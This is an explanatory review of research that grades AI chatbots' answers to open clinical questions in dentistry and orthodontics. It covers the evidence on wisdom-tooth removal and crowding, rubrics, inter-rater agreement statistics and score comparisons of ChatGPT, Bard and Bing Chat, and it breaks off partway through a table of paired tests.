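# Reliability of AI Chatbots on Open Clinical Questions in Orthodontics and Evidence-Based Dentistry

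## Clinical questions in dentistry and the chatbots that answer them

Since late 2022, dentists and patients have been able to type a clinical question into a general-purpose chatbot and get a fluent answer within seconds. A chatbot combines a large language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write an answer piece by piece, with a user interface and, in some products, a web search. In 2023, dental researchers began comparing chatbot answers with the published evidence. Some of these tests cover dentistry as a whole, and others cover only orthodontics, the branch that diagnoses and corrects misaligned teeth and jaws, mostly with braces, clear aligners and similar appliances.

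### One question and its evidence

Bhamra and Jathanna (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Language Models in Orthodontics*, asked three chatbots ten questions. The ninth was "Does extracting wisdom teeth (third molars) affect crowding later in life?" Crowding means that the front teeth overlap or twist because they lack room. According to Lyros, Vasoglou and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Third Molars on the Mandibular Anterior Crowding Relapse*, a dentist named Robinson blamed crowding on the erupting wisdom tooth in 1859 because he thought it pushed the whole row forward, and many orthodontists and oral surgeons still believe in such a force.

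To answer from evidence, a dentist needs a study that compares people who had their wisdom teeth removed with people who kept them, follows both groups for years, measures them in the same way, and ideally assigns people to the groups at random. Amberg, Kroeger and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom teeth removal and anterior alignment stability after orthodontic treatment*, found only one randomised trial that met their criteria, published by Harradine and colleagues in 1998. It enrolled 164 former orthodontic patients, of whom 77 completed it at least five years later. The researchers used Little's Irregularity Index, which adds up, in millimetres, the sideways gaps between the points where neighbouring front teeth should touch. The index rose by 0.8 mm in patients who had their wisdom teeth removed and by 1.1 mm in those who kept them, a difference well within what chance could produce. Even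 that result is uncertain, because more than half of the participants did not complete the trial.

One trial is not enough, so the dentist also needs to know what other studies exist. Amberg and colleagues started from 1,191 database records, read 13 papers in full and kept four, the trial and three cohort studies, whose groups were not randomly assigned. In two of the cohort studies, crowding increased slightly more in patients who had their wisdom teeth removed than in those who kept them, but none of the four studies showed a statistically significant difference. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and saw no support for routinely removing wisdom teeth to keep front teeth straight.

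Other reviewers covered a partly different set of studies. Lyros and colleagues included ten and found no clear connection. Palikaraki, Mitsea and Sifakakis (2024), in *Effect of mandibular third molars on crowding of mandibular teeth*, also included people who had never worn braces, and concluded that lower wisdom teeth may contribute to crowding. A good answer would therefore be that removal probably makes little difference to crowding, but the studies are weak, the reviews are not unanimous, and the operation carries risks, including nerve damage. "No" would earn some credit, but it leaves out most of what a dentist needs to advise a patient.

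### Evidence-based dentistry and its documents

Evidence-based dentistry combines the best research evidence with the dentist's expertise and the patient's needs and preferences. Decisions about wisdom teeth show why research evidence alone is not always enough. *Surgical removal versus retention* (2020), a systematic review from the international network Cochrane, found too little evidence to recommend either removing or keeping impacted wisdom teeth (teeth that cannot come through normally) that cause no symptoms and show no disease. The reviewers advised letting the patient's values and the clinician's expertise guide a shared decision, with regular check-ups if the teeth stay in.

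A systematic review collects and assesses the existing studies on a question. The reviewers set the question and the rules for including studies in advance, search several databases, and screen the results, usually with two people working independently. They then judge how much each study's design could have distorted its result. If the studies are similar enough, they combine the numbers in a meta-analysis. Amberg and colleagues could not do this because treatments, retainers and follow-up times differed too much between studies.

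A clinical guideline turns evidence into recommendations for practice. For the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Parameters of care for patients undergoing mandibular third molar surgery* (2020), a working group from specialties such as oral surgery, orthodontics and radiology had six months to search the literature, with each member covering their own field. The group graded the evidence from A, for meta-analyses of randomised trials, down to C, for expert opinion and case studies. It graded the strength of each recommendation separately, and the two grades can differ. For example, the advice to take a panoramic X-ray when considering surgery is a strong recommendation based on descriptive studies. A consensus statement records what a panel of experts agrees on, often where good trials are scarce. On the College's scale, expert agreement without other evidence is graded C.

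Guidelines also age and can conflict. In 2000, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to Britain's National Health Service, discouraged the removal of healthy impacted wisdom teeth. It began reviewing that guidance in 2016, paused the review in 2017 and discontinued it in January 2024. In the meantime, the College's working group argued that the policy only postponed many operations until patients were older and also had decay in the neighbouring molar. The group's list of therapeutic reasons for removal includes infection, decay and cysts, but not crowding. Germany's current guideline cites the 1998 trial for a secondary finding, that arch length decreased less after extraction. Amberg and colleagues doubt that such a weak study can support any general conclusion. A person or program searching the web for an answer may find any of these documents.

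Keeping up with the evidence is hard for a working dentist. New techniques arrive faster than committees revise their guidelines, and for many questions the research is thin. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceptions of Evidence‐Based Dentistry Among Final‐Year Dental Students* surveyed 276 students in six countries. Of these, 61.6% felt they had too little training in evidence-based practice, 52.5% lacked the time for it and 47.8% lacked access to the papers they needed. In *Motivators and barriers to engagement with evidence-based practice*, 23 of 51 dental trainees in the United Kingdom and Ireland named the tendency to follow their department's usual practice as a barrier, and the same number named lack of time. In a survey of Egyptian practitioners, *Knowledge and attitudes toward evidence-based cariology and restorative dentistry*, about four in ten agreed that a trusted source is difficult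 to find, and nearly as many agreed that the statistics make papers hard to understand.

A chatbot might fill this gap. In *Evaluation of the Performance of Generative AI Large Language Models*, Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2023) imagined it as a "chairside personal scientific consultant", able to answer while the patient is still in the chair.

### Open questions, exam questions and patients' questions

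Tests of chatbots in dentistry use quite different kinds of questions, so results from one kind of test do not carry over to another. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of these tests, including one with 200 multiple-choice items from the Polish final dentistry examination, one with 100 questions that orthodontic patients frequently ask, and one with ten open clinical questions. The last is from *Evidence-based potential of generative artificial intelligence large language models in orthodontics* (Makrygiannakis, Giannakopoulos and Kaklamanos, 2024).

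A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the chatbot only has to select it. Marking requires only an answer key, and a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. With an open question, the chatbot has to decide what belongs in the answer. It can be right on the main point yet leave out the dose, cite a superseded recommendation or add something false. If an examiner turned the wisdom-tooth question into a choice between "yes" and "no", a chatbot could score full marks without mentioning how weak the evidence is. Open questions are closer to what happens in a dental practice, but a human expert, or some substitute, has to grade the answers.

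In *Large AI Models in Dental Healthcare*, Helali, Abu Nada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded that performance in text-based clinical reasoning depends on the question format, how the case is described and the model used. For root-canal treatment, for example, reported accuracy was higher on questions taken directly from guideline statements than on open clinical queries. These results come from separate studies that used partly different models, so they cannot isolate the effect of format.

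The right kind of answer also depends on who is asking. A dentist uses technical terms and expects materials, doses and indications. A patient mostly wants to know whether to have the tooth out and what could go wrong. NICE publishes advice on wisdom teeth for both readers. *Guidance on the extraction of wisdom teeth*, written for clinicians, discusses the "prophylactic removal of pathology-free impacted third molars", while the patient notes, *Wisdom teeth removal*, explain what an impacted tooth is and advise against operating on healthy ones. Chatbots do not always use the right register. Giannakopoulos and colleagues asked their questions in professional language, yet Google's chatbot wrote of the "chewing surfaces of the back teeth" where a dentist would expect "occlusal surfaces", and one grader described another of its answers as very good but directed to patients.

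Patients' questions can also be harder to answer than their plain wording suggests, because the answer depends on the individual patient. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* points out that whether clear aligners or fixed braces suit someone depends on how severe the misalignment is, the state of the gums and whether the person will actually wear the aligners. Guidelines cannot supply these facts, and a chatbot cannot either unless it has been given them.

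### How a language model writes an answer

When a dentist types in the wisdom-tooth question, the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through the many layers of a neural network, where a mechanism called attention weighs how much each token bears on the others. The network therefore processes "crowding" differently when it appears beside "teeth" than when it appears beside "trains".

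At the end, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Current evidence does", for example, the token "not" might receive a high probability. The program picks a token, usually one of the most likely, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Because the pick normally involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers.

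The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next token in a large collection of books, articles and web pages, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that followed a little more likely. A second stage turns the model into an assistant. For ChatGPT, this stage began with further training on example answers. A separate "reward" model was then trained to score answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

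This procedure does not involve looking up trials or checking claims, and it can produce both correct sentences and convincing references to papers that do not exist. The chatbots that Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested answered many questions correctly without any search, so their conclusion that language models possess no factual knowledge of dentistry seems too strong. But a model can reproduce a fact only as far as its training made the right words likely, and readers cannot tell from an answer's fluency whether it did.

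A model's training data also contain no text from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. For the versions of ChatGPT in the 2023 comparisons, it was September 2021. The 2020 Cochrane review was published before then, but ChatGPT could not have drawn on the reviews by Lyros, Palikaraki and Amberg and their colleagues, which were all published later. Even when the current guidelines were published before the cutoff, an answer can be out of date, because the training text can also contain the older guidelines they replaced. With retrieval, the system first fetches documents from the web or a database and gives the model passages from them, on which it can base its answer.

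### The chatbots of 2023 and their successors

Giannakopoulos et al. and Makrygiannakis et al. tested the same four systems. Two were versions of ChatGPT, one free and one paid.

| Chatbot in 2023 | Company | Released | Language model | Live web access | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (free) | OpenAI | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | No | ChatGPT with newer models |
| ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI | March 2023 (GPT-4) | GPT-4 | No | ChatGPT with newer models |
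| Bing Chat | Microsoft | February 2023 | GPT-4, among others | Yes | Copilot |
| Bard | Google | March 2023 | LaMDA, later PaLM 2 | Yes | Gemini |

The research papers often call the two OpenAI versions "ChatGPT-3.5" and "ChatGPT-4". Bing Chat and the paid ChatGPT shared a language model, at least in part, so any difference between their scores reflects what Microsoft built around that model, including web search, and the other models Microsoft used for some tasks. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of web search. Web access also didn't guarantee that a chatbot would find the right document. On one question about early tooth decay, Bard and Bing Chat both missed recommendations that professional bodies had published.

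A dentist today would find all of these systems changed. By the time Makrygiannakis and colleagues published in April 2024, Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and Microsoft had turned Bing Chat into Copilot. ChatGPT kept its name, but OpenAI has replaced its underlying models several times and added web search, so access to the live web no longer distinguishes the three products.

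## How written answers are graded

Giannakopoulos and colleagues chose questions, set out what a full answer to each should contain, and put each question to each chatbot once. They then replaced the chatbots' names with letters and scored every answer from 0 to 10. Makrygiannakis and colleagues used the same procedure for orthodontics and scored all the answers again four weeks later. Other researchers have since reused the procedure with small changes, so its weaknesses affect a good part of the dental literature on chatbots.

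### Choosing the questions

Specialists at the dental school of European University Cyprus proposed questions from their own fields, and the authors agreed on 20. Each question had to interest a general dentist and have an "indisputable" answer supported by the evidence, and together the questions had to cover a broad range of routine care. One question asked at what age a child should first see a dentist. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry and the American Dental Association both recommend a visit when the first tooth appears, and by 12 months at the latest.

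Makrygiannakis and colleagues agreed on ten orthodontic questions that consensus statements or systematic reviews could answer. In *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, the researchers merged 117 questions into 45 and asked four outside orthodontic experts to review them for relevance.

Using only questions with settled answers makes grading possible, but it probably makes the test easier than dental practice, where dentists are most likely to look something up when the evidence is thin or contradictory. Martina, Cannatà and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Large Language Model-Based Chatbots Versus Clinicians as Sources of Information*, asked five chatbots eight yes/no questions about malocclusion (misaligned teeth or jaws) and scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The median score was 4 on heredity and on whether untreated malocclusion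 gets worse, where the literature largely agrees. It was 1 on whether malocclusion affects posture or causes disorders of the jaw joint, where the evidence is weak. These results suggest that leaving out unsettled questions raises the scores, though eight questions are too few to establish a rule.

Clinicians disagree on such questions too. In the same study, 54.9% of general dentists but only 25.9% of orthodontists considered malocclusion a risk factor for jaw-joint disorders. A grader who relied on personal opinion would mark the same answer right or wrong depending on their training. An unsettled question can still have a good reference answer. For the wisdom-tooth question, that answer would describe the uncertainty, and a chatbot would lose marks for sounding certain.

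### Writing the reference answer

The specialists supplied the evidence for the 20 dental questions, mainly from guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and systematic reviews. The graders received a reference answer for each question, and that answer counted as 10 out of 10.

In *Assessing the reliability of ChatGPT* (2023), Tanaka, Gasparello and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions about clear aligners and other orthodontic topics and then answer them. Five graders scored the answers, and the researchers took the median. The graders' scores diverged, which the researchers saw as the normal range of views within orthodontics. Makrygiannakis and colleagues objected that the study had no objective standard of comparison. The objection is fair, since a median of opinions shows how much orthodontists liked an answer, and they may like one that contradicts the trials.

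A reference answer can be incomplete. One grader noticed that ChatGPT-4 had listed a correct point missing from the answer key, and wanted to award an extra mark for it. A grader who followed the key strictly would have given that point no credit.

Guidelines also differ between countries, as Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Even within Britain, NICE and the Royal College of Surgeons disagreed about healthy impacted wisdom teeth, so an answer that earned full marks against one document could lose marks against the other. In *Performance of chatbots for clinical decision-making in orthodontics and dentofacial orthopedics*, Soheilifar, Doroudgar and colleagues took all 60 questions, 20 of them open, from the guideline of the American orthodontists' association. This guarantees a reference answer for every question, but a chatbot that follows another country's guideline may lose marks.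 Naming the country in the question would reduce this risk.

*Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information* (Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies that compared chatbots with individual orthodontists, expert panels, textbooks, answer keys or summaries of evidence. The reviewers warn that these standards are not interchangeable, because an answer that is adequate by one may be incomplete by another.

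### Asking only once

Both the dental and the orthodontic researchers asked each question once, without rephrasing it or following up, to imitate a dentist who needs a quick answer. Makrygiannakis and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison. With follow-up questions, they would have had to decide on their number, wording and detail, and each chatbot might have needed different ones. Giannakopoulos and colleagues knew that ChatGPT can answer the same question differently at different times, but chose not to complicate their design.

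These are good reasons to leave out follow-up questions but weaker reasons to ask each question only once, because a researcher can repeat the identical question in a new conversation without any of those complications. A low score on a single answer may reflect the chatbot's usual performance or an unlucky attempt. Averaging over 20 questions evens out some of this luck, but only in the overall score. Other researchers asked each question three times in *Can AI chatbots accurately provide information on orthodontic risks?* (2025), and Soheilifar and colleagues had five researchers ask each one.

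The result also applies only to the version that gave the answer, so *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a reporting checklist for studies of chatbot health advice, includes the model's name and version. Researchers cannot always supply these. Bhamra and Jathanna tested the free version of Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and cites sources. Perplexity can pass questions to different language models, so the scores in their study apply to the product rather than to one particular model.

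### Hiding the chatbot's name

In both the dental and the orthodontic study, the graders saw a letter in place of each chatbot's name, so that their opinion of a company would not influence the score. However, each chatbot kept the same letter across questions. One grader in the dental study commented that the answers from "LLMA and LLMB" were both correct and similar. A grader who recognised a chatbot once could recognise it again by its letter, and a grader who never did could still carry an impression of "A" from one question to the next.

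Bing Chat was probably easy to recognise because its answers cited references, which the authors describe for no other chatbot. The graders tried to look these references up. In *Evaluating the Response of AI-Based Large Language Models to Common Patient Concerns*, the researchers copied all the answers into a Word document and removed signs of style or brand before grading. This makes the comparison fairer, but if the researchers also remove links, the graders don't judge everything a dentist would see. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, the researchers presented 108 answers in random order and told the graders not to guess which chatbot had written them, but acknowledge that a preference for bullet points or continuous prose could still reveal which chatbot wrote an answer.

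Another weak point is that both graders of the dental study were also its authors, so they were not independent of the choice of questions. They declared no conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that they favoured a company. But authors may apply their own reference answers more strictly or more generously than an outsider would, which would shift all the scores together. The problem was more direct in Bhamra and Jathanna's study. They were its only authors, and both graded the answers after one of them had put the questions to the chatbots, so at least one grader had already seen which chatbot wrote each answer. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* avoided this by having one investigator collect the answers and two other periodontists (gum specialists) grade them.

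Matos and colleagues often could not tell from a paper whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading. They judged the risk of bias to be moderate in ten of the 16 studies they reviewed and low in six, including the one by Makrygiannakis and colleagues.

### The rubric and its four qualities

Giannakopoulos and colleagues and Makrygiannakis and colleagues published their rubrics as supplements. The articles themselves name four qualities but do not define them or give the points for each. The graders' comments and the definitions in later studies show roughly what they mean:

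- **Comprehensiveness** is how much of the necessary content the answer covers. One grader found key points missing from three of the four chatbots' answers to a question on oral pathology.
- **Scientific accuracy** is whether the statements agree with current evidence. One grader deducted marks because ChatGPT-3.5 advised removing all decayed tissue from a tooth, while the reference answer called for selective removal.
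- **Clarity** is whether a reader can follow the answer and find a recommendation in it. ChatGPT-4 answered an orthodontic question with two positive and two negative effects, and a grader complained that this gave "no clear direction".
- **Relevance** is whether the answer deals with the question. Asked about a root-canal treatment, Bard added causes of failure that were correct but did not answer what the dentist had asked.

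Accuracy can conflict with giving a clear direction. If the evidence is balanced, an answer that lists two effects on each side may be the most accurate, and a grader who wants a clear direction then rewards false certainty.

In the dental and orthodontic studies, each grader gave each answer one total score. Bhamra and Jathanna scored the four qualities separately, so their results show differences among the qualities that a total can hide. The last column gives the unweighted mean of the four scores.

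| Answer | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy | Clarity | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o mini on removable or fixed retainers | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Perplexity on painkillers for orthodontic pain | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the first answer is well written and largely unreliable, while the second is fairly good throughout. Averaging can hide a dangerous error even more completely. An answer about antibiotics that covers every point clearly but gives ten times the correct dose might score 10 for comprehensiveness, clarity and relevance and 2 for accuracy, which averages to 8.

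A comprehensive answer is not necessarily accurate. Bhamra and Jathanna found that more comprehensive answers from ChatGPT 4o mini and iASK tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.72, but the correlation for Perplexity was only 0.17.

Researchers could report accuracy separately from the total score, or cap the total for any answer that could harm a patient. These changes would still miss some problems. Matos and colleagues found that openly dangerous advice was uncommon in orthodontic answers, and that missing warnings and overgeneralised recommendations were more typical. A missing warning lowers the comprehensiveness score, but it may lower it no more than a missing detail about price does.

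### Five-point scales and the Global Quality Score

Many orthodontic researchers instead use a five-point scale, usually called a Likert scale, but the meaning of each point varies between studies. In *An evaluation of orthodontic information quality regarding artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot technologies* (Arslan, Kahya and colleagues, 2024), 5 meant evidence-based information, 4 adequate information, 3 insufficient information, 2 incorrect information and 1 no response. This scale combines the evidence behind an answer, its completeness and its correctness in one score. It also ranks a wrong answer above no answer, although no answer is usually safer for a patient.

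*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Search Tool for Patients* (Alkhamees, 2024) used a scale from "very poor" to "very good", which left each grader to decide what counted as good. Five orthodontists largely agreed about ChatGPT-4's definition of impacted canines (eye teeth), with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45. They agreed less about its answer on whether such teeth are painful, a single sentence saying that they can be (mean 2.8, standard deviation 1.3). Some may have rated this answer highly for being correct and others poorly for being too short, but the scores alone don't show why they differed.

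The Global Quality Score, also called the Global Quality Scale, rates how useful a text is to patients. In the version that Martina and colleagues used, 1 means the text is very unlikely to help a patient, 3 means it is somewhat useful but lacks important topics, and 5 means it reads very well and is highly useful. None of the five descriptions covers accuracy, so if they are taken literally, a fluent and fairly complete answer with a false claim could score 4. Martina and colleagues evidently considered the evidence, since they gave poorly supported explanations about posture and the jaw joint a median score of 1, but another team could apply the same wording differently.

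More detailed scales leave less to the grader's judgment. *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations* uses separate five-point scales for accuracy, logic, practicality, terminology and completeness, and describes every level. On its accuracy scale, a 3 allows minor errors and a 2 means obvious factual errors. The study also tried a language model as a grader. *Comparative efficacy of six contemporary large language models in prosthodontic patient education* scores the four qualities of the 0–10 rubric separately, on five points each.

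| Scale | What it measures | What it omits or hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 rubric, one total (Giannakopoulos and colleagues) | Closeness to a reference answer | Which quality lost the marks |
| Five points, from "no response" to "evidence-based" (Arslan and colleagues) | Correctness, completeness and evidence together | Clarity, and the harm of a wrong answer compared with none |
| Five points, from "very poor" to "very good" (Alkhamees) | The grader's overall opinion | The reason for the opinion |
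| Global Quality Score (Martina and colleagues) | Flow, coverage and usefulness to patients | Accuracy, unless graders add it themselves |
| Separate five-point scales (*Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*) | Each quality by itself | The possible harm from an error |

Multiplying does not correctly convert a score from one scale to another. A five-point scale starts at 1, so its midpoint of 3 corresponds to 5 out of 10, not 6. Even then, the levels on the two scales describe different things. Matos and colleagues did not combine their 16 studies in a meta-analysis, partly because the scales differed.

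### Scoring again after four weeks

Makrygiannakis and colleagues had two specialist orthodontists score the same 40 answers twice, four weeks apart. Neither grader's average for any chatbot moved by more than 0.2 points. This is reassuring, but individual scores could have risen and fallen without changing the average much, and the published tables do not compare each grader's first scores with their second. Graders may also remember answers after four weeks. The second round tests only the graders, because the chatbots did not answer again.

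### Measuring agreement between graders

Researchers usually report several statistics for agreement, and a high value does not always mean that the graders gave similar scores. Suppose grader A gives three answers 4, 6 and 8, and grader B gives them 2, 4 and 6.

**Correlation** (Pearson's *r*) measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. Spearman's version uses the ranks instead of the scores. Here both equal 1, the highest possible value, although the graders never gave the same score. B is always two points stricter, and a constant difference doesn't affect either correlation.

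**Cronbach's alpha** measures how consistent the graders' scores are when added together. For *k* graders:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the graders' variances / variance of the summed scores)

The variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely scores spread. It is 4 for each grader, or 8 in total. The summed scores are 6, 10 and 14, with a variance of 16, so α = 2 × (1 − 8/16) = 1. Alpha also doesn't reflect B's strictness.

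**The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)** has several forms. The form for absolute agreement counts a consistently strict grader as disagreement. For *n* answers and *k* graders, the ICC of a single grader's score is:

ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE)/n)

MSR measures how much the answers' average scores differ, MSC measures how much the graders' averages differ, and MSE measures the remaining variation. The answers average 3, 5 and 7, and the overall average is 5, so MSR = 2 × (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 8. The graders average 6 and 4, so MSC = 3 × (1 + 1)/1 = 6. Grader B scores every answer two points below grader A, so no variation remains and MSE = 0. The ICC is therefore 8/(8 + 0 + 2 × 6/3) = 8/12, or 0.67.

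For the mean of both graders' scores, the ICC is higher, 0.80 in this example, because averaging dilutes each grader's peculiarities. Giannakopoulos and colleagues report both values for the two graders of their 20 questions:

| Chatbot | Pearson's *r* | Cronbach's alpha | ICC, single grader | ICC, mean of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
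| Bard | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Bing Chat | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

They did not name the form of ICC, but the published means and standard deviations fit the absolute-agreement form. They called the reliability high because every alpha exceeded 0.6, which is a lenient threshold. Martina and colleagues required 0.80, but they used alpha to compare a chatbot's repeated answers. A high alpha in an abstract therefore may not measure agreement between graders.

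The graders disagreed about ChatGPT-4 enough to affect the comparison. One scored it 1.9 points higher than ChatGPT-3.5, and the other only 0.6 points higher. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores, calculated from the published figures, was about 1.9 points for both ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat, so ChatGPT-4's low ICC does not mean that the graders were more careless with its answers. The same amount of disagreement lowers the ICC more when the answers are similar in quality, and ChatGPT-4's answers were more alike than Bing Chat's, which ranged from very poor to excellent.

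In *Evaluating the evidence-based potential of six large language models in paediatric dentistry* (Dermata, Arhakis and colleagues, 2025), the second grader was more lenient than the first, giving all six chatbots a higher average in both rounds of scoring. In the first round, ChatGPT-4o averaged 7.60 from the first grader and 8.45 from the second, and the correlation between their scores was 0.95. Together with the published standard deviations, these figures give an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of about 0.52. Dermata and colleagues report 0.975, which those figures cannot produce under either the absolute-agreement or the consistency form of the ICC, so the reported value may describe another comparison or contain an error.

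Researchers often also test whether the graders' scores differ significantly, and treat a nonsignificant result as proof that the graders agree. With ten or 20 answers, such a test can miss a real difference. It also cannot detect disagreements that cancel out, as when one grader scores higher on half of the answers and lower on the rest. Most teams then average the scores. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* points out that averaging makes a panel's estimate more stable but does not remove the disagreement.

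*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* used a simpler measure, the share of answers that received identical scores or scores within one point of each other. This measure is easy to understand, but one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. On Arslan and colleagues' scale, two graders would count as agreeing if one called an answer incorrect and the other called it merely insufficient.

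Practice also helps graders apply a rubric in the same way. The surgeons who graded the 108 pharmacology answers first practised together on ten others. Giannakopoulos and colleagues considered practice unnecessary because both graders had the reference answer. But graders can agree perfectly and still mark incorrectly if the reference answer is wrong. For example, if it contains a superseded recommendation, two well-trained graders will both deduct marks from a chatbot that gives the current one.

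## ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat compared on the same questions

Giannakopoulos and colleagues published their dental study in December 2023, and Makrygiannakis and colleagues published the orthodontic one in April 2024. Two researchers, Kostis Giannakopoulos and Eleftherios Kaklamanos, worked on both. The teams used nearly identical methods but got very different rankings. ChatGPT-4 came first and Bing Chat last in the dental study, but Bing Chat came first in the orthodontic study, well ahead of ChatGPT-4. The reversal is still worth understanding because many newer comparisons are just as small, although the scores can't help anyone choose a chatbot today.

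### The scores

Each score is the average of two graders' marks out of 10. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, using the method described below. Neither article reports them.

| Chatbot | Study | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Range | Approximate 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | Dental (20 questions) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 3.5–10.0 | 6.4–8.0 |
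| ChatGPT-3.5 | Dental | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.0–9.0 | 4.8–7.0 |
| Bard | Dental | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.0–10.0 | 4.2–7.2 |
| Bing Chat | Dental | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.5–10.0 | 3.8–7.0 |
| Bing Chat | Orthodontic (10 questions) | 7.1 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 2.3–10.0 | 5.2–9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | Orthodontic | 4.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.3–7.3 | 3.5–5.9 |
| Bard | Orthodontic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.0–8.8 | 3.0–6.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Orthodontic | 3.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 2.0–5.3 | 2.9–4.7 |

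In the dental study, few of Bing Chat's answers scored close to its average of 5.4. Its median was 3.5, so its ten weakest answers averaged at most 3.5 and the other ten must have averaged at least about 7.3. ChatGPT-4's worst answer also scored 3.5. A dentist asking a single question was therefore much more likely to get a poor answer from Bing Chat than the 1.8-point gap between the two chatbots' averages suggests.

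The order also depends on the choice of average. By median, Bard moves ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 in the dental study and falls behind it in the orthodontic one, but first place stays the same in both.

In the orthodontic article, the sentence introducing the table of average scores ranks ChatGPT-4 first, followed by ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Bing Chat, but the table has Bing Chat first and ChatGPT-3.5 last. The table is almost certainly right. Bing Chat's four averages, from two graders in two rounds, were 7.3, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.0, for an overall average of 7.1, and the abstract and discussion also match the table. The sentence is nearly the same as one in the dental article, where that order is correct, so the authors may have carried it over from the earlier manuscript.

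### How the Friedman and Wilcoxon tests work

Both teams first used the Friedman test, which checks whether several chatbots differ when they answer the same questions. It ranks their scores within each question, from lowest to highest. When the dental researchers asked how to treat early decay between two teeth, both versions of ChatGPT scored 9, Bing Chat 2.5 and Bard 1. Bard therefore gets rank 1, Bing Chat gets rank 2, and the two ChatGPTs share ranks 3 and 4, so each gets 3.5. All four scored 9 on the age of a child's first dental visit, so each gets rank 2.5. Ranking within a question removes the effect of easy and hard questions, because the ranks for every question add up to ten.

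The test then adds up each chatbot's ranks. For *n* questions and *k* chatbots with rank totals *R*, and leaving aside a correction for ties, the statistic is:

χ² = 12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × (sum of the squared *R*) − 3 × n × (k + 1)

If the four chatbots were equally good, each total over the 20 questions would be close to 50. Four totals of exactly 50 give a statistic of 12/400 × 10,000 − 300 = 0. The further apart the totals are, the larger the statistic and the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of a spread at least as large as the one observed if the chatbots were equally good.

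The p-value was 0.046 in the dental study, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and 0.004 in the orthodontic study. These correspond to χ² values of about 8.0 and 13.3. Dividing χ² by n × (k − 1), where n is the number of questions and k the number of chatbots, gives Kendall's W, which is 0 when the ranks show no pattern and 1 when the chatbots rank in the same order on every question. W is roughly 0.13 for the dental questions and 0.44 for the orthodontic ones, so the order of the chatbots changed a great deal from one dental question to the next and was more stable in orthodontics.

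A Friedman test doesn't identify which chatbots differ, so both teams compared them in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B by 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 points on four questions and loses by 1 point on a fifth. The test ranks the differences from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest, so the ranks of A's wins add up to 14 and its loss has rank 1. If the two chatbots were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, which makes 32 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. Four of these are at least as lopsided as 14 to 1 in either direction, so p = 4/32, or 0.125. Even five wins out of five would give p = 2/32, or 0.0625, so five questions can never produce a significant result at the usual 0.05 level, however bad one of the chatbots is.

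In *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, Garrocho-Rangel, Aranda-Romo and colleagues (2024) recommend such rank tests for small samples and for scores that do not follow a bell curve, which fits both studies. They also warn that these tests estimate the size of a difference poorly.

### The rankings after a correction for six comparisons

Comparing four chatbots in pairs takes six tests. If all four were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The tests are not independent, since each chatbot appears in three of them, but the risk of a false positive is still well above 5%. The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *Statistics decrypted*, a review of good statistical practice, describes as dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For six comparisons,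 the threshold is 0.0083. Neither article reports such a correction.

| Pair | p, dental | Higher average | p, orthodontic | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.008 | ChatGPT-4 | 0.011 | ChatGPT-4 |
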